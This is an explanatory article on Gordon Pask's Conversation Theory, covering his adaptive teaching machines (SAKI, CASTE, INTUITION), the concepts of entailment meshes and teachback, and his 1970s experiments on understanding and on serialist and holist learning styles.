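# Gordon Pask's Conversation Theory and the book Conversation, Cognition and Learning (1975)

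## From teaching machines to three books, 1950s to 1976

The British cybernetician Gordon Pask (1928–1996) and a small group of colleagues developed Conversation Theory, an account of how people learn, in the 1960s and 1970s. Pask took a conversation as the unit of study, whereas much of the experimental psychology of the time studied a single learner responding to a stimulus. In a conversation, two participants question, command and explain things to each other, and a learner counts as understanding a topic only after both explaining it and deriving it from other topics. A participant is usually a person, but it can also be a group, or one of two points of view within a single person. Pask set the theory out in *Conversation, Cognition and Learning* (1975) and two companion volumes, *The Cybernetics of Human Learning and Performance* (1975) and *Conversation Theory* (1976).

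The theory grew out of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and organisations. The field's central idea is feedback, as when a thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off accordingly. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in his book *Cybernetics* (1948). Pask, who had trained in geology and mining, read it at Cambridge, where he had arrived in 1949 to study medicine. According to Bird and Di Paolo, in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, he had found a subject wide enough for all his interests. He also met a physics student, Robin McKinnon-Wood, and they built machines together for the rest of their lives. After graduating they set up System Research Ltd to sell the machines. It gradually became a research laboratory, and by 1976 Britain's Social Science Research Council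 was sponsoring its work on learning.

### Machines that adapted to the learner

Pask built the first of these machines, Musicolour, in 1953. It turned a musician's playing into a light show and had no teaching function. Its filters picked out features of the sound, such as pitch and rhythm, which determined the coloured patterns it projected. If the player kept repeating a phrase, the machine became less sensitive to it and varied its own settings, which encouraged the player to try something else. The pairing of sounds with lights developed during the performance as player and machine responded to each other. After watching people use Musicolour and its successors, Pask concluded that they wanted a stable relationship with the machine more than any particular score.

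Pask extended the idea to training. In 1956 he, his wife Elizabeth and McKinnon-Wood applied for a patent on a family of devices that included SAKI, the self-adaptive keyboard instructor. SAKI taught people to operate a Hollerith key punch, a twelve-key device that clerks, mostly women, used to punch data into cards for processing.

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner's better-known teaching machines took every learner along the same path. Hack Education (2015), a site on the history of education technology, explains that learners could set their own pace but could not change the order of the lesson, and that the steps were so small that learners rarely made mistakes. If they made errors more than 5 to 10 per cent of the time, the programme needed rewriting. Pask thought difficulty could not be set in advance. In a 1958 article he argued that "difficult" can only mean difficult for a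 particular trainee, and that an average scale would almost certainly never fit any one person. Difficulty also changes from moment to moment for the same person. The patent application gives a practical reason for adjusting to these changes. An operator who gets data too slowly, or with too many hints, becomes bored, and one who gets too much too fast becomes discouraged.

As Bird and Di Paolo describe SAKI, the trainee sits in front of a display of four exercise lines, each of twenty-four characters, and a panel of cue lights arranged like the keyboard. At first the items appear slowly and at an even rate, and a bright light shows which key to press. Each item has a capacitor that stores more charge the faster the trainee responds correctly. By the end of the fourth line, the machine has a crude electrical record of what the trainee can and cannot do. It then returns to the line with the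 slowest average response. From then on, the charge on each capacitor controls how its item appears. If the trainee has been quick, the cue light is dimmer and goes out sooner, and there is less time to answer. Reducing this help tends to bring mistakes back, and SAKI then restores the light and the extra time. Training is complete when the trainee needs no cue lights and has equal time for every key.

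A prototype had changed the difficulty of a whole line at once, according to the trainee's average. Performance swung back and forth because the task kept becoming too hard and then too easy, so the designers made the difficulty of each item adjust separately. Stafford Beer, a management cybernetician and friend of Pask's, described training on the machine. He soon went straight to the 7, but he kept failing to find the 3, so it came up more often and more slowly. When he forgot the 5, which he had nearly learned, its fading light came back.

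Using SAKI, Beer, a complete novice, was hitting eight keys a second within forty-five minutes. That would be 28,800 an hour, about three times the rate of a very good professional, and Bird and Di Paolo suspect that he was only doing single-key exercises. They report that ordinary trainees took four to six weeks, with two thirty-five-minute sessions a day, to reach between 7,000 and 10,000 key depressions an hour. In a 1982 retrospective, Pask, SAKI's inventor, estimated that it cut training time by 30 to 50 per cent, a figure he called "slightly arcane". Sales were modest on any count. After Cybernetic Developments bought the rights in 1961, it sold or leased about fifty machines, some to customers who wanted a status symbol more than a trainer. Horwood, whose company distributed SAKI, writes in *Does interactivity require multimedia?* that an earlier manufacturer, Solartron, was "said"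 to have sold over 200.

Better evidence comes from the laboratory. *A Brief Account of Work on Adaptive Teaching and Measuring Systems* (Pask, 1966), a survey of the work since 1954, sets out the general rule behind such machines, which is to give the learner the least help that still allows progress. The machine helps by simplifying each problem before presenting it, and it keeps a running average of the learner's rate of correct answers. It simplifies the problems as little as it can, as long as this average is not falling and, whenever the amount of help stays the same, is rising.

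Pask then compared machines that followed such a rule with machines that did not. In a speed-reading experiment, the machine lengthened or shortened the reading time for twenty learners according to their last comprehension score. For another twenty, the time fell by two seconds a trial regardless of performance, until it reached the first group's average final time. The first group averaged 33.75 correct answers a session and the second 27.90. In another experiment, learners had to apply one of two rules to patterns of lamps. They needed an average of 274 trials to become proficient with a fully adaptive machine, 343 when chance decided which rule they practised, and 371 when the difficulty also rose by fixed steps. These gains were real but modest, and they came from narrow skills that a person can master in a few hours. Independent evidence was scarce. Gaines, writing in 1967, knew of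 only one major experiment on adaptive training, in which moderate difficulty had worked better than easier or harder conditions.

More consequentially, the level of difficulty never settled for a few learners but kept oscillating. In their records Pask found runs of mistakes that seemed deliberate, each followed by a change in the way the machine was teaching. He thought these learners were giving wrong answers in order to "talk to" the machine, because they had no other way of telling it anything. For some skills, on more elaborate machines, about 30 per cent of learners did this. The learners said that they "become involved" with the device, and the behaviour died away when Pask put a delay or a random event into the feedback loop, so that a mistake no longer had a predictable effect. Oscillation alone would have been weak evidence, since the SAKI prototype had oscillated merely because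 of the way it set difficulty.

He responded by giving learners a proper channel. In what he called a metasystem, the learner could state a preference for one type of practice, and if the machine's choice was different, the learner's counted in proportion to his or her success so far. A beginner had no say and a proficient learner had complete control. Pask reported that metasystems taught more effectively than simple adaptive machines, without giving figures. The change meant that two kinds of exchange were now going on, one made up of problems and answers and another about how the teaching should proceed. Pask drew the general lesson in the same paper. Teaching is the control of learning, and the typical form of interaction that changes what a human being knows is a conversation. He insisted that he meant this literally, and that lamps and buttons could stand in for spoken words so long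 as they could do the same work. (He would later deny that anyone converses with a teaching machine.)

### The experimenter as participant

In key punching, a trainer can learn nearly everything that matters from response times and errors, so SAKI's designers could treat the trainee as a black box, an object whose inner workings they did not need to know. But in a subject such as physics, two students may give the same right answer for different reasons, and an experimenter needs some way to find out what each is thinking.

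Pask (1976), in *Conversation Theory*, began with the obvious method of talking to learners about how they are learning while they learn. He acknowledged that the talk interrupts the learning, that ordinary language is ambiguous, and that the experimenter becomes a participant who influences the result. The classical experiment avoids these problems by isolating the subject and recording only stimulus and response, but Pask thought it lost far too much information. He proposed that as the isolation approaches the ideal, the information an observer gets about conscious thought falls "very rapidly to the vanishing point", and that an observer learns the most by watching an appropriate dialogue. He argued for this without measurements, and a psychologist of the classical school might answer that what people say about their thinking is a poor guide to it. Part of Pask's reply was to ask learners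 for more than talk, as his choice of language shows.

His solution was to divide the experimenter's job in two. An external observer sets rules for how to act and what to discuss, then watches as an agent follows them in conversation with the learner. The agent can be a human interviewer or a machine. Pask mostly described a mechanised system, a computer-controlled tutorial installation called CASTE, partly because doing so forced him to say exactly what could and could not be mechanised. He also thought no human could cover a large subject while following the observer's instructions precisely and having every exchange recorded.

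The learner and the agent converse in a language that Pask called L. The observer describes their conversation in L*, which is ordinary language and which the learner also uses to agree to take part. For example, if a student of electricity asks the agent why a lamp in a circuit has gone dim, the question is in L, and the observer's note that the student has asked for an explanation is in L*. L need not consist of words and may be a set of diagrams or symbols, but it must let speakers ask real questions, give real commands, describe things, give instructions for doing them, and refer to "I" and "you" as well as to objects.

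A well-chosen L also removes much of the ambiguity, because the learner can often act instead of speaking, and a computer can record the actions. Pask warned against lumping these actions together as "behaviour", because they differ in kind. A learner may press a key in response to a light, build a working model, which amounts to an explanation, or trace a route through the subject, which shows how he or she gets from one explanation to the next. The learner therefore has to produce something that either works or does not, instead of giving a report of his or her thinking that may be unreliable.

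Pask admitted that no technique removes the remaining objection, that the learner has entered into a kind of contract and the agent, human or mechanical, biases what follows. He answered that a classical experiment imposes different but equally heavy constraints, and that with a system like CASTE the observer can estimate the bias afterwards, though not predict it. This is a fair defence of the method against its rival, but it does not establish whether findings from such a regulated exchange hold in an ordinary classroom. Pask gave a good part of the 1976 book to situations that depart from the standard one. From the whole argument he concluded that "the basic unit of psychological/educational observation is a conversation", the claim on which the theory rests.

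### The three books

Much of the theory first appeared in long joint papers. Monoskop's *Gordon Pask*, a bibliography in an online archive, lists two from 1973. Pask and Bernard Scott wrote one on CASTE, and Pask, Scott and Dionysius Kallikourdis wrote the other, a 124-page paper on "conversations and individuals". The same three published another of nearly that length in January 1975.

*Conversation, Cognition and Learning*, published by Elsevier, is the central work and the longest, at 570 pages. It describes techniques for making thought observable and gathers the ideas behind them into a single theory. In the 1976 preface Pask called it a "point of departure", the stage at which his ideas were coherent enough to count as a theory that evidence could support. *The Cybernetics of Human Learning and Performance*, published by Hutchinson, has 347 pages. It continues his introductory book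 of 1961, *An Approach to Cybernetics*, and covers the machines and experiments from which the theory came. The annotated list *Books by Gordon Pask* commends its clear explanation of how to run "subjective" experiments within an objective frame. The book uses few symbols, but in the preface, reprinted in dusan's *Gordon Pask* (2011), Pask warns that he has given ordinary phrases "rather exact meaning" to avoid symbols, and he refers the reader to a glossary.

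*Conversation Theory*, also published by Elsevier and 402 pages long, applies the theory to education and to epistemology, the study of knowledge. It adds results obtained since 1973 on styles of learning, innovation and learning to learn. Pask wrote that people should ideally read *Conversation, Cognition and Learning* first, but given its "600 odd pages" he allowed that they could start with the 1976 book if they took some statements on trust. The later book restates the groundwork more briefly in its introduction and revises some of the notation, so symbols do not always match between the two volumes.

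In *What is conversation theory?* (2021), Manning also treats *Conversation, Cognition and Learning* as the book that sets up the theory, but he groups the other two together as developing or revising it. Pask's own description of *The Cybernetics of Human Learning and Performance* seems the better guide, since he cites it for the history of his ideas. Pask labels that book "1975a" and Manning labels it "1975b".

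Pask shared the credit for all this work. In the preface to *Conversation, Cognition and Learning*, excerpted at length on Monoskop, he named two colleagues above all, Brian Lewis and Scott. Lewis had shared his interest in cognition since the early 1960s. Later, at the Open University, Lewis read the 1976 manuscript in detail, and Pask freely adopted his revisions. Scott came to the laboratory about when Lewis left. He wrote appendix material and the index for the first book and did the detailed referencing for the last. Kallikourdis joined during the final year of writing and contributed an appendix.

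At the University of Illinois, the physicist Heinz von Foerster ran the Biological Computer Laboratory, where researchers were reaching conclusions similar to those of Pask's group. Pask thought the two groups' work differed mainly in notation and field of application. The American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch had encouraged both groups, but nobody had planned the resemblance, and only irregular personal contact sustained it. At the Illinois laboratory, Lars Löfgren refined the mathematics of self-reproducing systems, which Pask used in his account of how ideas persist in a mind. The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana also worked there. Maturana's theory of autopoiesis describes living things as systems that continually produce their own components, and Pask regarded it as the biological counterpart of his own stable systems of thought.

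By 1976 Pask was wary of claiming originality, which he called "something of a snare". He wrote that most of his group's discoveries about learning restated what well-informed teachers already believed; their contribution was to specify exactly which strategies learners use and what kind of reproduction an understanding is.

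## What the theory says: concepts, agreement and understanding

A pupil who understands something, in Pask's sense, can reproduce a way of bringing it about and a way of deriving it from other things the pupil knows.

### Concepts and agreement

A topic is a relation to be learned, such as "circle" or "simple harmonic motion", and a concept is a procedure that brings the topic about. Someone with a concept of a circle can produce one, on paper or in the imagination. A stored picture of a circle is not a concept in this sense, and the sentence "all its points lie at the same distance from the centre" counts only if the person can use it.

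In *Conversation Theory* Pask took his vocabulary from computing. A program is a list of instructions, and it does nothing until someone compiles it, which means setting it up in a particular machine in a form that the machine can run. A concept is a program that a brain holds stably in this form. (The 1975 version of the theory had treated concepts as procedures in the course of being carried out. The revision makes it easier to describe a concept that is ready for use but idle.) He wrote a procedure as a pair:

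Procedure = ⟨Prog, Inter⟩

Prog is the program. Inter, short for interpretation, compiles it and ties its terms to particular things. Changing either half gives a different procedure.

These programs are looser than the ones computers usually run. Pask borrowed from Lotfi Zadeh's work on fuzzy sets and treated the program in a concept as a class of ways to reach roughly the same result. A learner who explains a topic picks one of these ways and sets it out in order, so an explanation represents a concept but does not cover all of it.

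Pask used the example of a circle to show how two people can agree while doing quite different things. One fixes the point of a compass and sweeps the pencil round. The other takes a cylinder and slices it straight across. The two methods share almost no steps, but both produce a circle. Pask called this sameness of result semantic agreement. It does not require the two people to share words or mental pictures, and he allowed a margin of tolerance when judging whether two results match. Participants have syntactic agreement when their statements are consistent. When they have both kinds of agreement about a topic, the topic has the same meaning for them.

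The circle example also shows why matching results are not enough for understanding. The person with the saw may know nothing about centres and radii, and the person with the compass may never have thought of a circle as a section of a solid. Each can produce a circle without knowing how it connects with anything else, so Pask also asked for a derivation.

### The entailment mesh

Suppose that an expert on some subject derives a topic T from two others, P and Q. In Pask's scheme the derivation is acceptable only if it also works in the other directions, so that P follows from Q and T, and Q follows from P and T. One of Pask's own topics, the efficiency of a heat engine, fits the pattern. Asked what efficiency relates, an expert might answer that it relates the work done to the heat used:

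efficiency = work ÷ heat

The same equation can be used to find the heat from the work and the efficiency, or the work from the heat and the efficiency. An entailment mesh is a network of topics joined by such derivations.

The circularity matters because Pask defined a memory as a procedure that reconstructs a concept. A learner who has forgotten "heat used" can rebuild it from the other two topics. In a one-way chain of derivations, a learner who forgot a topic at the bottom could not recover it from the topics above. A learner who forgets two of the three topics is stuck unless one of them can be derived some other way. Efficiency can be, because for an ideal engine it also equals the difference between the high and low temperatures divided by the high one. Pask therefore expected a person who could derive topics in many ways to hold a more coherent body of knowledge than one who had learned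 a single derivation for each.

A closed loop can still be empty, as when a dictionary defines two words in terms of each other. Pask therefore gave every topic a behaviour graph, a set of programs for building working models of the topic. The behaviour graph shows what a learner may do to bring a topic about, while the links in the mesh show which topics the learner may come to know from which others.

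A full mesh has no beginning or end, which makes it a poor guide for a student. To turn it into an entailment structure, the expert chooses one topic as the head and decides how far below it to go. The topics at the lower edge are primitive, meaning that the course takes them for granted. The display omits the return links that made the mesh circular, but they remain in the underlying network. If the expert chooses a different head, the same mesh yields a different course. For instance, a general principle that was a step towards a particular result can become the head, with that result as one of its examples. The expert also labels the topics with properties, such as "real" or "abstract", until each topic has a unique combination. Students can then look for a topic by what it is about.

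### Two oscillators and an analogy

Pask used mechanical and electrical oscillators as an example of two topics joined by an analogy. A weight on a spring moves back and forth in a regular pattern called simple harmonic motion, and the same pattern occurs in electrical oscillators.

The learner has two benches, one for mechanics and one for electricity. Each is a modelling facility, the apparatus on which a learner explains a topic by building something that works. On the mechanical bench the learner can hang a weight from a spring, pull it down and let go. On the electrical bench he or she can connect a charged capacitor to a coil, and the charge then surges back and forth between the capacitor's plates. In an idealised version of either device, with no friction or electrical resistance, the quantity that oscillates obeys the same rule:

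acceleration = −ω² × displacement

For the weight, displacement is its distance from the resting position, and ω² is the stiffness of the spring divided by the mass. For the circuit, charge takes the place of distance, and ω² is 1 divided by the product of the coil's inductance and the capacitance. In Pask's notation, the learner has two procedures, ⟨Prog a, Inter x⟩ and ⟨Prog a, Inter y⟩, which are the same program under two interpretations.

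An analogy in this theory contains a difference as well as a similarity. The two oscillators are similar because they follow the same rule, and different because one is mechanical and the other electrical. Without that difference, they would be a single topic on the map. Pask found the same division in the philosopher Mary Hesse's analysis of scientific analogies, and applied it to light and sound. Colour corresponds to pitch and intensity to loudness, but people can use an analogy before they have settled all of its terms. For example, sound needs a medium to travel through, and physicists once supposed that light had one too, the aether.

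To explain the analogy, the learner builds a working model on each bench and then couples the two so that corresponding quantities match while both run together. With the oscillators, this might mean choosing a weight and a capacitor that give both the same period. The requirement to run the models together arose because learners in Pask's earlier set-up, who had mostly stated analogies formally, kept asking to compare the models.

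Learners can learn the analogy in several ways. Some understand both oscillators first and then connect them. Others understand the spring, learn the analogy, and use it to work out the circuit. A learner may also begin with the coupling, before understanding either device, on the hunch that the two share a pattern. Pask accepted such an explanation only provisionally, until the learner had filled in both models.

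### A tutorial from explore to understood

The tutorial follows fixed rules. Pask's mechanised version displays the entailment structure, and the lamps at each topic show the learner's progress on it.

The learner begins by exploring, picking out a topic by its properties and seeing slides of examples and counterexamples, with no commitment to learn it. The learner next chooses an aim, which is the topic they eventually want to understand, such as the electrical oscillator. At first some students chose aims from the layout of the display, with comments such as "it's the next one up". Pask then added a check, in which students answer multiple-choice questions about the properties of the chosen topic and show their confidence in each alternative. A student who scores below a threshold, typically 0.8, goes back to exploring.

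Once the learner has an aim, they set a goal, which is a topic to work on now. Usually a topic can be a goal only if the learner already understands the topics beneath it or they are assumed knowledge for the course. Work on the goal may include a demonstration, which is a card that fits over the bench, with instructions for building a model. The learner then has to explain the topic by building a model without the card. The model must run and produce the relation in question.

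Repeating the demonstration does not count as an explanation. The equipment records which demonstrations each student has used so that it can reject copies. This test applies the definition of a concept as a class of procedures. A learner who has the concept should be able to produce another procedure from the class, while one who has only memorised the steps probably cannot.

The topic is marked "understood" after agreement at two levels. Pask divided L, the language of the tutorial, into a lower level for bringing topics about and an upper level for deriving them. At the lower level, the learner's model must agree with one that the behaviour graph allows. At the upper level, the learner must show how to derive the topic from others by a route that the map allows. The sequence of lamps records that route. The learner can then use the topic as a step towards the next goal.

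Teachback applies the same test without the machinery. The learner teaches the topic to a human tutor, who acts as the student and asks how the thing works and then how the learner arrived at that account. Pask regarded teachback as a special form of the interviews that the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky had used with children, in which the experimenter joins in and asks "how" and "why". He added the condition that the learner reach an understanding of each topic discussed. He thought this condition was fundamental but admitted that the belief "could be faulted". Teachback is harder for an outsider to check than the mechanised tutorial, because part of the subject matter stays in the tutor's head.

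### Participants and the bodies that run them

So far, the participants could be two people, or a person and a piece of equipment. Pask wanted a wider definition, so he distinguished two ways of counting individuals. An M-individual (M for mechanical) is a body or machine, which an observer identifies in the usual way, as an object with a place in space and time. A P-individual (P for psychological) is a self-maintaining system of concepts. This idea extends the account of memory. If memories maintain concepts by rebuilding them, something must maintain the memories too, and Pask continued this series until he reached a whole set of procedures that sustain one another. He compared such a system to a set of beliefs that a person actively holds, and to what sociologists call a role.

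A P-individual needs at least one M-individual to run it, but the two need not match one to one. Two P-individuals can share a brain, and one P-individual can extend over several brains, as when a group works from a common point of view. Pask also counted a strict conversation as a P-individual, with the participants as its parts.

A student working alone can therefore act as both learner and teacher. A student of electricity might work out why the charge in a circuit keeps returning, and then ask, as a sceptical tutor would, what would happen without the coil. Both roles run in one brain, so nobody else can observe the exchange. When a second person takes over the questioning, part of the process moves into that person's brain, and an observer can record what passes between the two.

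Pask treats analogy the same way. A student who sees that the spring and the circuit follow one rule has taken two points of view and found that they agree, which is why Pask described analogies as "petrified agreements". However, the evidence for internal participants is thin. In a tutorial that allows only one aim at a time, their dealings with each other never show up as separate stretches of behaviour, and Pask called them "imaginary" in that setting. He said that either way of counting was legitimate and defended the P-individual mainly for its convenience, including that it avoids puzzles about which brain a shared concept belongs to. Convenience is a reasonable ground for choosing a unit of description, but it is not evidence that a mind at work contains two participants rather than one person changing approach.

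### How far agreement can be trusted

Two people can easily believe that they agree when they do not. A student who says "I see" may have misunderstood, and the tutor may wrongly take the remark as a sign of understanding because he or she hoped for one. Pask held that without something to refer to, such as a puzzle or a model, participants cannot reach some kinds of agreement at all, and an observer cannot be sure what other kinds of agreement consist of. He drew support from the Soviet psychologist Lev Landa, who taught adolescents logic through grammar and concluded that nobody can teach logic without interpreting it in some subject such as grammar.

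Requiring both a model and a derivation removes the most common illusions. A student who has only memorised the definition of a circle will be unable to produce one, and a student who has only practised with a compass will be unable to relate the circle to other concepts. Some illusions can still survive. A pendulum closely follows the rule for simple harmonic motion when its swings are small, and departs from it as they grow. A student who believed the rule held for swings of any size could build a good model, give a sound derivation and agree with the tutor until somebody tried a wide swing, because their agreement would cover only the cases they had tried.

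Agreement also differs from truth, as Pask readily accepted. If the subject matter rests on a false theory, a correct model is correct only in terms of that theory. A student could understand the aether in this sense. Pask's limited defence was that the participants have at least made their procedures work in some world, "perhaps a very bizarre world", which is more than a vague accord.

Much then depends on the map, which sets out one expert's thesis about the subject. Pask called it an "obvious and valid objection" to such schemes that an outsider imposes the index on the people who are conversing. In his example of the gas law, a beginner takes pressure to be how much push there is and temperature to be how hot something feels, while an advanced student understands both in terms of molecules in motion. Each could build a model and give a derivation, and each would understand the law relative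 to a different map. Pask allowed the simpler map so long as nothing in it would have to be taken back later. He also had a program through which a student could take on the role of expert and add topics, so a learner with an original derivation need not be permanently shut out. Even then, the mark "understood" means that the learner has understood the topic as this map presents it. Teachers who examine pupils on a syllabus accept a similar restriction.

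Nothing in the definitions so far guarantees that understanding lasts. Pask built that into the formal theory. He wrote π(n) for the stock of concepts and memories that a learner has at the nth step of a conversation, and put the steps in order:

π(0) ⊂ … ⊂ π(n) ⊂ π(n+1) ⊂ …

Each stock contains the one before it, so the learner gains topics and never loses any. This is a postulate, and a tutorial record in which topics stay marked as understood cannot count as evidence for it. But Pask turned it into a prediction that understood topics should be indelible within a single conversation on a single map, and fairly resistant to interference when the learner recalls them in another setting. His definition of understanding settles in advance what the learner has to build and derive, so he cannot dismiss every failure by saying that the learner had never really understood. To test the prediction,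 an experimenter has to examine the same learners again after an interval, and preferably compare them with others who studied the same material without having to show that they understood it.

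## Experiments on learning in the 1970s and what they showed

Pask's group compared learners who had to show understanding with learners who didn't have to, and did so several times. The group also collected a great deal of evidence about people's different learning styles, but this evidence bears much less directly on the theory.

### CASTE and INTUITION

The laboratory machine was CASTE, short for Course Assembly System and Tutorial Environment. Its computer ran the tutorial on a lit map of the subject, gave learners only as much help as they needed, and recorded every step. It also used learners' confidence in each possible answer to a question to calculate how unsure they were and how much confidence they had in the right answer.

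CASTE was too bulky and expensive for a school, and Pask wanted teachers to see the equipment as something they might one day buy. His group therefore built a cheaper, portable version called INTUITION, from "individual tuition". Its map came in prewired units of 30 or 35 topics, and the learner put plugs into sockets to explore a topic or choose it as an aim or goal. A small computer with 16k of memory could run the tutorial, which had previously needed a share of a much larger machine.

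The subject matter ranged from about 60 topics for heat engines to about 500 for statistics. Teachback needed a human tutor instead of this equipment, but a session could last only about an hour and a half. Pask found the method impractical for large subjects, such as the long course on probability that he used in schools.

*Questions for Conversation Theory* (Pangaro, 2017) dates CASTE to the 1960s and THOUGHTSTICKER, a tool for building maps, to the 1970s. A learner on CASTE could have only one aim at a time, whereas one or more experts using THOUGHTSTICKER could attend to different topics while building a map. Pask was interested in what happened when they compared the results, because he thought new analogies came from comparing points of view.

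### Whether understanding lasts

In an early experiment, part of which Pask and Bernard Scott published in 1972, sixteen students learned to classify an invented group of animals called Clobbits. After a test, eight of them did teachback. The other eight went through a similar routine, but the experimenter accepted correct answers without asking for explanations. The individual scores that Pask printed show that everyone in the teachback group improved between the first session and the second, while everyone in the other group got worse. The teachback group's average rose from 20.4 out of 30 to 28.5, and the other group's fell from 22.8 to 16.1.

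*Styles and Strategies of Learning* (Pask, 1976) describes a larger experiment with 62 students from two London polytechnics. Each student spent 20 to 24 hours on it, in sessions about two weeks apart. Each studied two subjects from printed teaching programmes, one with real teachback and the other with the imitation. The subjects included the Gandlemullers (a second invented group of animals), the operon (a set of genes that a cell switches on and off together) and reasoning about probabilities.

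Pask expressed each student's score after teachback as a percentage of the score before it. The group averages were between 84 and 116 per cent with real teachback and between 38 and 71 per cent with the imitation. Every student did better with real teachback. The difference cannot be explained by one subject being easier, because the design alternated which subject received real teachback.

These results are the best evidence for the theory of understanding, since the students had the same teaching material and similar sessions, and differed mainly in whether they had to explain what they had learned. They reveal less about what understanding consists of. Real teachback required a derivation as well as an explanation, so the comparison cannot show whether the derivation added anything. The retention tests also emphasised explanation, which students had practised in only one of the two conditions.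 The same result could have been predicted without Pask's account of concepts and memories, by assuming that people remember what they have put into their own words.

Understanding did not make memories indelible either. One group averaged 84 per cent after real teachback, but scores varied widely, so some students had clearly forgotten part of what they had known. However, Pask had predicted indelible memories only within a single conversation.

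In a different sort of test, 56 students used INTUITION for 18 to 26 hours each, but school timetables kept interrupting them and spoiling the records. Pask therefore gave summary figures for only eleven carefully studied sixth-formers at Henley Grammar School, who used the full system. He compared them with two groups of ten who only had to answer multiple-choice questions about each topic. One group had the full map, and the other had a map without its analogies.

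| Condition | Learners | Average final test score (%) | Average minutes per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation required, full map | 11 | 96.5 | 9.3 |
| Correct answers only, full map | 10 | 67.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct answers only, no analogies on the map | 10 | 67.0 | 12.8 |

The pupils who had to explain each topic scored far higher and needed less time, even though their task was more demanding. This suggests that explaining a topic makes the next one easier to learn. But Pask did not say how he assigned learners to the three groups, and the Henley pupils may have been more able to begin with.

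### Serialists, holists and versatile learners

Pask noticed that learners tended to take one of two kinds of route through the maps. A serialist works on one topic at a time and moves on only when sure of it. A holist works on several topics at once toward a more distant aim. A typical serialist question about Gandlemullers is which kind has no "sprongs", one of the animals' invented body parts. A holist is more likely to ask whether there are more kinds with one feature than with another. Some holists made up their own categories. One sorted the animals into gentle ones, discovered early, and aggressive ones, discovered later, although the material contained nothing about temperament or dates of discovery.

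These extremes appeared when learners had to show understanding of every topic. For ordinary study, Pask described two tendencies, which he called operation learning and comprehension learning. Operation learners pick up rules and details but may not see how they fit together. Comprehension learners get the overall picture but may be unable to use it. He called learners who do both well "versatile".

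Each tendency has a characteristic failing. Pask called the use of empty analogies "globetrotting", as when a student says that a termites' nest is like an ant hill and an ant hill is like a city, but cannot say what they have in common. "Improvidence" is the failure to use a good analogy. An improvident student who has mastered the electrical oscillator learns the mechanical one from scratch, even after being told that the same equation describes both. When Pask stopped asking for explanations on INTUITION, comprehension learners were more prone to globetrotting. When he also removed the analogies from the map, operation learners were more prone to improvidence. Pask had predicted both results, though the experimenters counted these errors by subjective estimate.

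To classify the 62 polytechnic students, Pask let them study freely from information cards and state their purpose each time they consulted the material. Those he classed as comprehension learners worked with about three cards at once on average, and the operation learners with fewer than two. The procedure was not neutral, because the experimenter could see how well students were doing and persuade them to adopt a suitable strategy. Pask also excluded the students, fewer than one in ten, who settled on no strategy.

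Pask's group later developed the Spy Ring History test, which took between one and two hours. Students memorised five lists of paired names, such as Boris and Abel. The lists showed which spies could communicate with each other in every fifth year from 1880 to 1900. Each list described a network that would have been obvious from a diagram, but the students never saw one. Some of the questions that followed, such as "How could Abel communicate with Boris in 1890?", favoured students who remembered details. Others, such as what went wrong with the spy system around 1885, favoured students who had grasped how the networks changed. The lists contained enough information to answer every question, so a versatile student could do well on both kinds.

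More than 150 students took the test, and 23 of them later used INTUITION. Pask published a score for each of the 23, which was positive if the student leaned towards operation learning and negative if the student leaned towards comprehension learning. All thirteen who became serialists on the machine had scored at least 0.35, and none of the ten who became holists had scored above 0.10. This is an unusually clean separation for a psychological test, but Pask also advised some students which strategy to adopt based on their test results, so for them the agreement may partly reflect the advice.

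The test also had practical problems. It failed when Pask gave it to large groups, because students treated it as an examination and learned the lists by rote. In his interviews, many science sixth-formers said the way their subjects were taught had given them serial habits. Noel Entwistle, an educational psychologist who summarised Pask's research in 1978, found this test and its companion, the Smuggler's test, long and possibly biased towards science students. Other researchers later tried a short questionnaire. In each trial with postgraduates, a single item separated holists from serialists, and the item differed each time.

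If styles are partly habits, teaching might change them. The Henley pupils averaged 9.7 minutes per topic in their first INTUITION unit and 6.6 in the next, and the share of failed explanations fell from 12 to 2 per cent. Pask thought they had learned something about their own learning and become more versatile, though they had also had time to get used to the apparatus.

He tried to teach the same skills without the machine, to 24 sixth-formers and students at a college of education. They were to imagine they had missed all the lectures for a course and had two hours to read for the examination. The reading was a jumble of extracts from writers as different as Jung and Wittgenstein. After training in how to organise a subject and recognise faults such as globetrotting, they repeated the exercise with new extracts. Their average mark rose significantly, and they drew more connections between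 the topics. A dozen paid volunteers who spent the middle sessions studying the training texts, without instruction in using them, did not improve. Three of the 24 did worse after training, and all three leaned towards operation learning.

### Matching teaching to style

Pask's most striking results came from comparing teaching that suited the learner's style with teaching that did not. After the Clobbit experiment, the same sixteen students learned about Gandlemullers from a printed programme. The serialist version went step by step, and the holist version began with the broad pattern. Half the students received the version that matched their style, and half received the other. Pask reported that matched students averaged 29.5 out of 30 and mismatched students 13.7, with no overlap between the two sets of scores. Among the mismatched students, the four serialists scored between 7 and 9,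 while the holists averaged about 19.

In the experiment with 62 students, each studied one subject from a matched programme and another from a mismatched one. Pask found that every student scored higher with the matched programme. Group averages were above 90 per cent for matched programmes and mostly between 33 and 46 per cent for mismatched ones.

His table of these results contains errors. For one group of comprehension learners it gives 47 per cent for the matched programme and 90 per cent for the mismatched one. This contradicts his statement about every student, and the two figures were probably swapped. Another entry gives an average of 98 per cent with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) of 20.1, which is impossible for percentages with so high an average. Neither error overturns the general pattern, but the published figures need checking against the original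 records.

In an experiment on CASTE, students learning probability theory under a fixed teaching strategy that matched their style did only modestly better than those who chose their own route, while those taught with a mismatched strategy did much worse. The matched students averaged 61 per cent and the mismatched students 31.5 per cent. Those who chose their own route averaged 52.2 per cent, although their scores varied much more than those of the matched group. The best results, an average of 96 per cent, came when CASTE adjusted to each student, kept the student's uncertainty within limits and required understanding.

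To support matching, an experiment has to show that each type of learner does best with the material designed for that type. Pask's experiments meet this requirement, unlike many later studies of learning styles. The weakness of Pask's experiments is that his own group classified the students, wrote both versions of the material and set the tests. The results may also have little bearing on ordinary textbooks, which mix overview with detail, because he made the two versions as different as his theory said learners were. Pask mentioned that John Daniel and a group led by A. Dirkzwager had carried out replications, but he did not give their results.

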